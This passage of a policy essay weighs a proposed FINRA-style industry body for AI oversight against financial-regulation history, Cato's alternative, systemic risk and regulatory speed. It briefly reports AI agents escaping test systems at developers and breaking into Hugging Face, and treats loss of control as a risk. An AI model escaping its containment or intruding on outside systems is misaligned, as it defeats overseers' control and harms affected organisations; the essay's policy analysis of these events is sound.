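Graham Steele, of the Roosevelt Institute, objects to letting an industry body replace public oversight. Cornell Policy Review's *The Perils of Self-Regulation* makes a similar point about the years before 2008, when financial firms assured regulators that they were managing the risks of credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. INSEAD Knowledge also calls self-regulation insufficient, though necessary, and notes that it has hardly ever succeeded in the technology industry.

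Thomas's plan partly answers this criticism. A body with compulsory membership, an independent majority and a supervisor that can overrule it is very different from banks vouching for themselves. But these protections require an act of Congress, and the administration has so far produced a voluntary accord. If the industry body were created first and the supervisor got its powers later or never, Steele's objection would apply in full.

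The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, expects the opposite problem, in which the government gradually takes control. When Congress gave stock exchanges wide powers to govern themselves in 1934, the SEC was supposed to intervene only in an emergency. Its chairman William Douglas said the government would keep a shotgun "behind the door". Self-regulation proved inadequate in places, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power to review and change the exchanges' rules. The SEC now supervises the exchanges so closely that self-regulation has lost some of the speed it was meant to provide.

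Cato also sees a constitutional difficulty, because Congress can't give a private body power over unwilling companies unless public officials stay in charge. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court found early in the case that FINRA probably could not use a fast procedure to expel a broker before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI body that could keep a model off the market would have similar power. Closer supervision by officials would make the body safer in court but slow its work.

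Thomas has already accepted much of this, since the supervisor he proposes would approve the rules and decide on suspensions. He agrees that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency the same advantages, including high salaries and quick rule-making, but notes that it never has. Growing federal control is also not necessarily a failure. Cato itself says that some changes in securities regulation were justified, and anyone worried about catastrophe should want officials to step in if the industry body performs badly.

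Cato proposes instead several small private bodies, each under an agency that knows the subject. One could test for cyber risks under the federal cybersecurity agency and another for biological risks under the health department, while CAISI set minimum standards for all. Only public officials could fine a developer or block a model. This would use existing expertise better, but it would also encourage evaluators to compete, and developers might look for the most lenient one. Similar competition helped to corrupt credit ratings before 2008. Cato recognises the danger and relies on the minimum standards to contain it. Dividing the work by subject does not suit loss of control, because an escaped agent could cause any sort of damage and no existing agency specialises in preventing loss of control.

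### Good conduct and systemic risk

FINRA was built mainly to police how brokers treat their customers and the market. A broker can obey such rules while holding the same assets as everyone else and borrowing in the same way. Much of the danger before 2008 came from that shared exposure and from borrowing that no regulator could see as a whole. Congress later created a committee of regulators, the Financial Stability Oversight Council, to watch the entire system. Thomas considers a similar committee for supervising AI but rejects it as cumbersome.

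A body that examined AI developers one at a time could miss the risks they share too. Suppose five developers hire the same contractor to isolate their test systems, and all five pass their examinations. If the contractor has made a mistake, agents could escape from all five in the same week. Something like this happened on a small scale at Anthropic, where all three incidents involved one contractor's test systems.

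Thomas intends his industry body to deal with catastrophic risk, a broader task than FINRA's, so the model's origin in broker regulation doesn't settle the question. To reduce systemic risk, the law would have to make some person or office map the contractors, cloud providers and safety tools that developers share, and give it the authority to make the other developers check for a dangerous fault when one of them finds it. In July, Anthropic chose to check because it had read OpenAI's announcement. The supervisor is probably better placed than the industry body for this work, since Thomas would also put the supervisor in charge of the rules for open-weight models, whose developers may not be members of the industry body.

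### How the speeds compare

| Step | Days after OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July | What the step required of developers |
|---|---|---|
| EU enforcement powers begin | 12 | Compliance with a law that already existed |
| White House accord | 70 | Nothing enforceable |
| The Commission makes its information requests public | 85 | Answers to formal questions |
| California sues OpenAI | 118 | Nothing unless a court orders it |

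These reactions were quick compared with financial reform after the 2008 crisis. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act 22 months after Lehman failed, and parts of Basel III took far longer to come into force. But the fast steps in 2026 either used existing law or imposed no binding duty. By early December, the US government had written no new binding safety rules for developers in response to the incidents.

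The models changed much faster. GPT-5.6 was OpenAI's leading public model family when the agents broke into Hugging Face. By mid-November the company had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked second overall in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). If OpenAI released a leading model every five months, it would release four more before a rule that took as long as Dodd-Frank arrived.

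Progress may also be accelerating. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined internal data at Anthropic and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It estimated that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. At that pace, models improve as much during a two-year delay as they used to in four years. The estimate covers only one company and a type of task that suits AI, and Anthropic withheld from publication most of the evidence METR found most informative. Regulators in other countries therefore can't easily check a figure they would need to decide how fast to act.

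Some AI rules stay useful longer than others. A duty to keep dangerous tests off the internet makes as much sense for the next model as for the last one, but a list of dangerous capabilities or a threshold based on computing power may need revision several times a year. Legislators could write the lasting duties into law and let a supervisor change the rest, roughly as Thomas proposes.

Binding rules face another obstacle besides speed. According to Coffee's theory, reform comes only after a crisis makes voters angry, but the victims in 2026 were a small number of organisations, some of which had not noticed the intrusions. An incident that is easy to recover from may be too small to make legislators act. If so, governments would be waiting for a survivable disaster that is serious enough to change the law. Several leading developers have asked for federal regulation, which few banks did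 before 2008, and this gives some reason for hope. But the developers may still oppose any provisions that would slow them down.

The Commission's decision on formal investigations will come first. If the decision establishes that a developer's duty to assess risk covers internal research, the EU will have a binding rule for the activity that went wrong in 2026. If the research exemption protects the two companies, EU lawmakers would have to amend the AI Act to cover such tests, months after they agreed to postpone some of its other duties.
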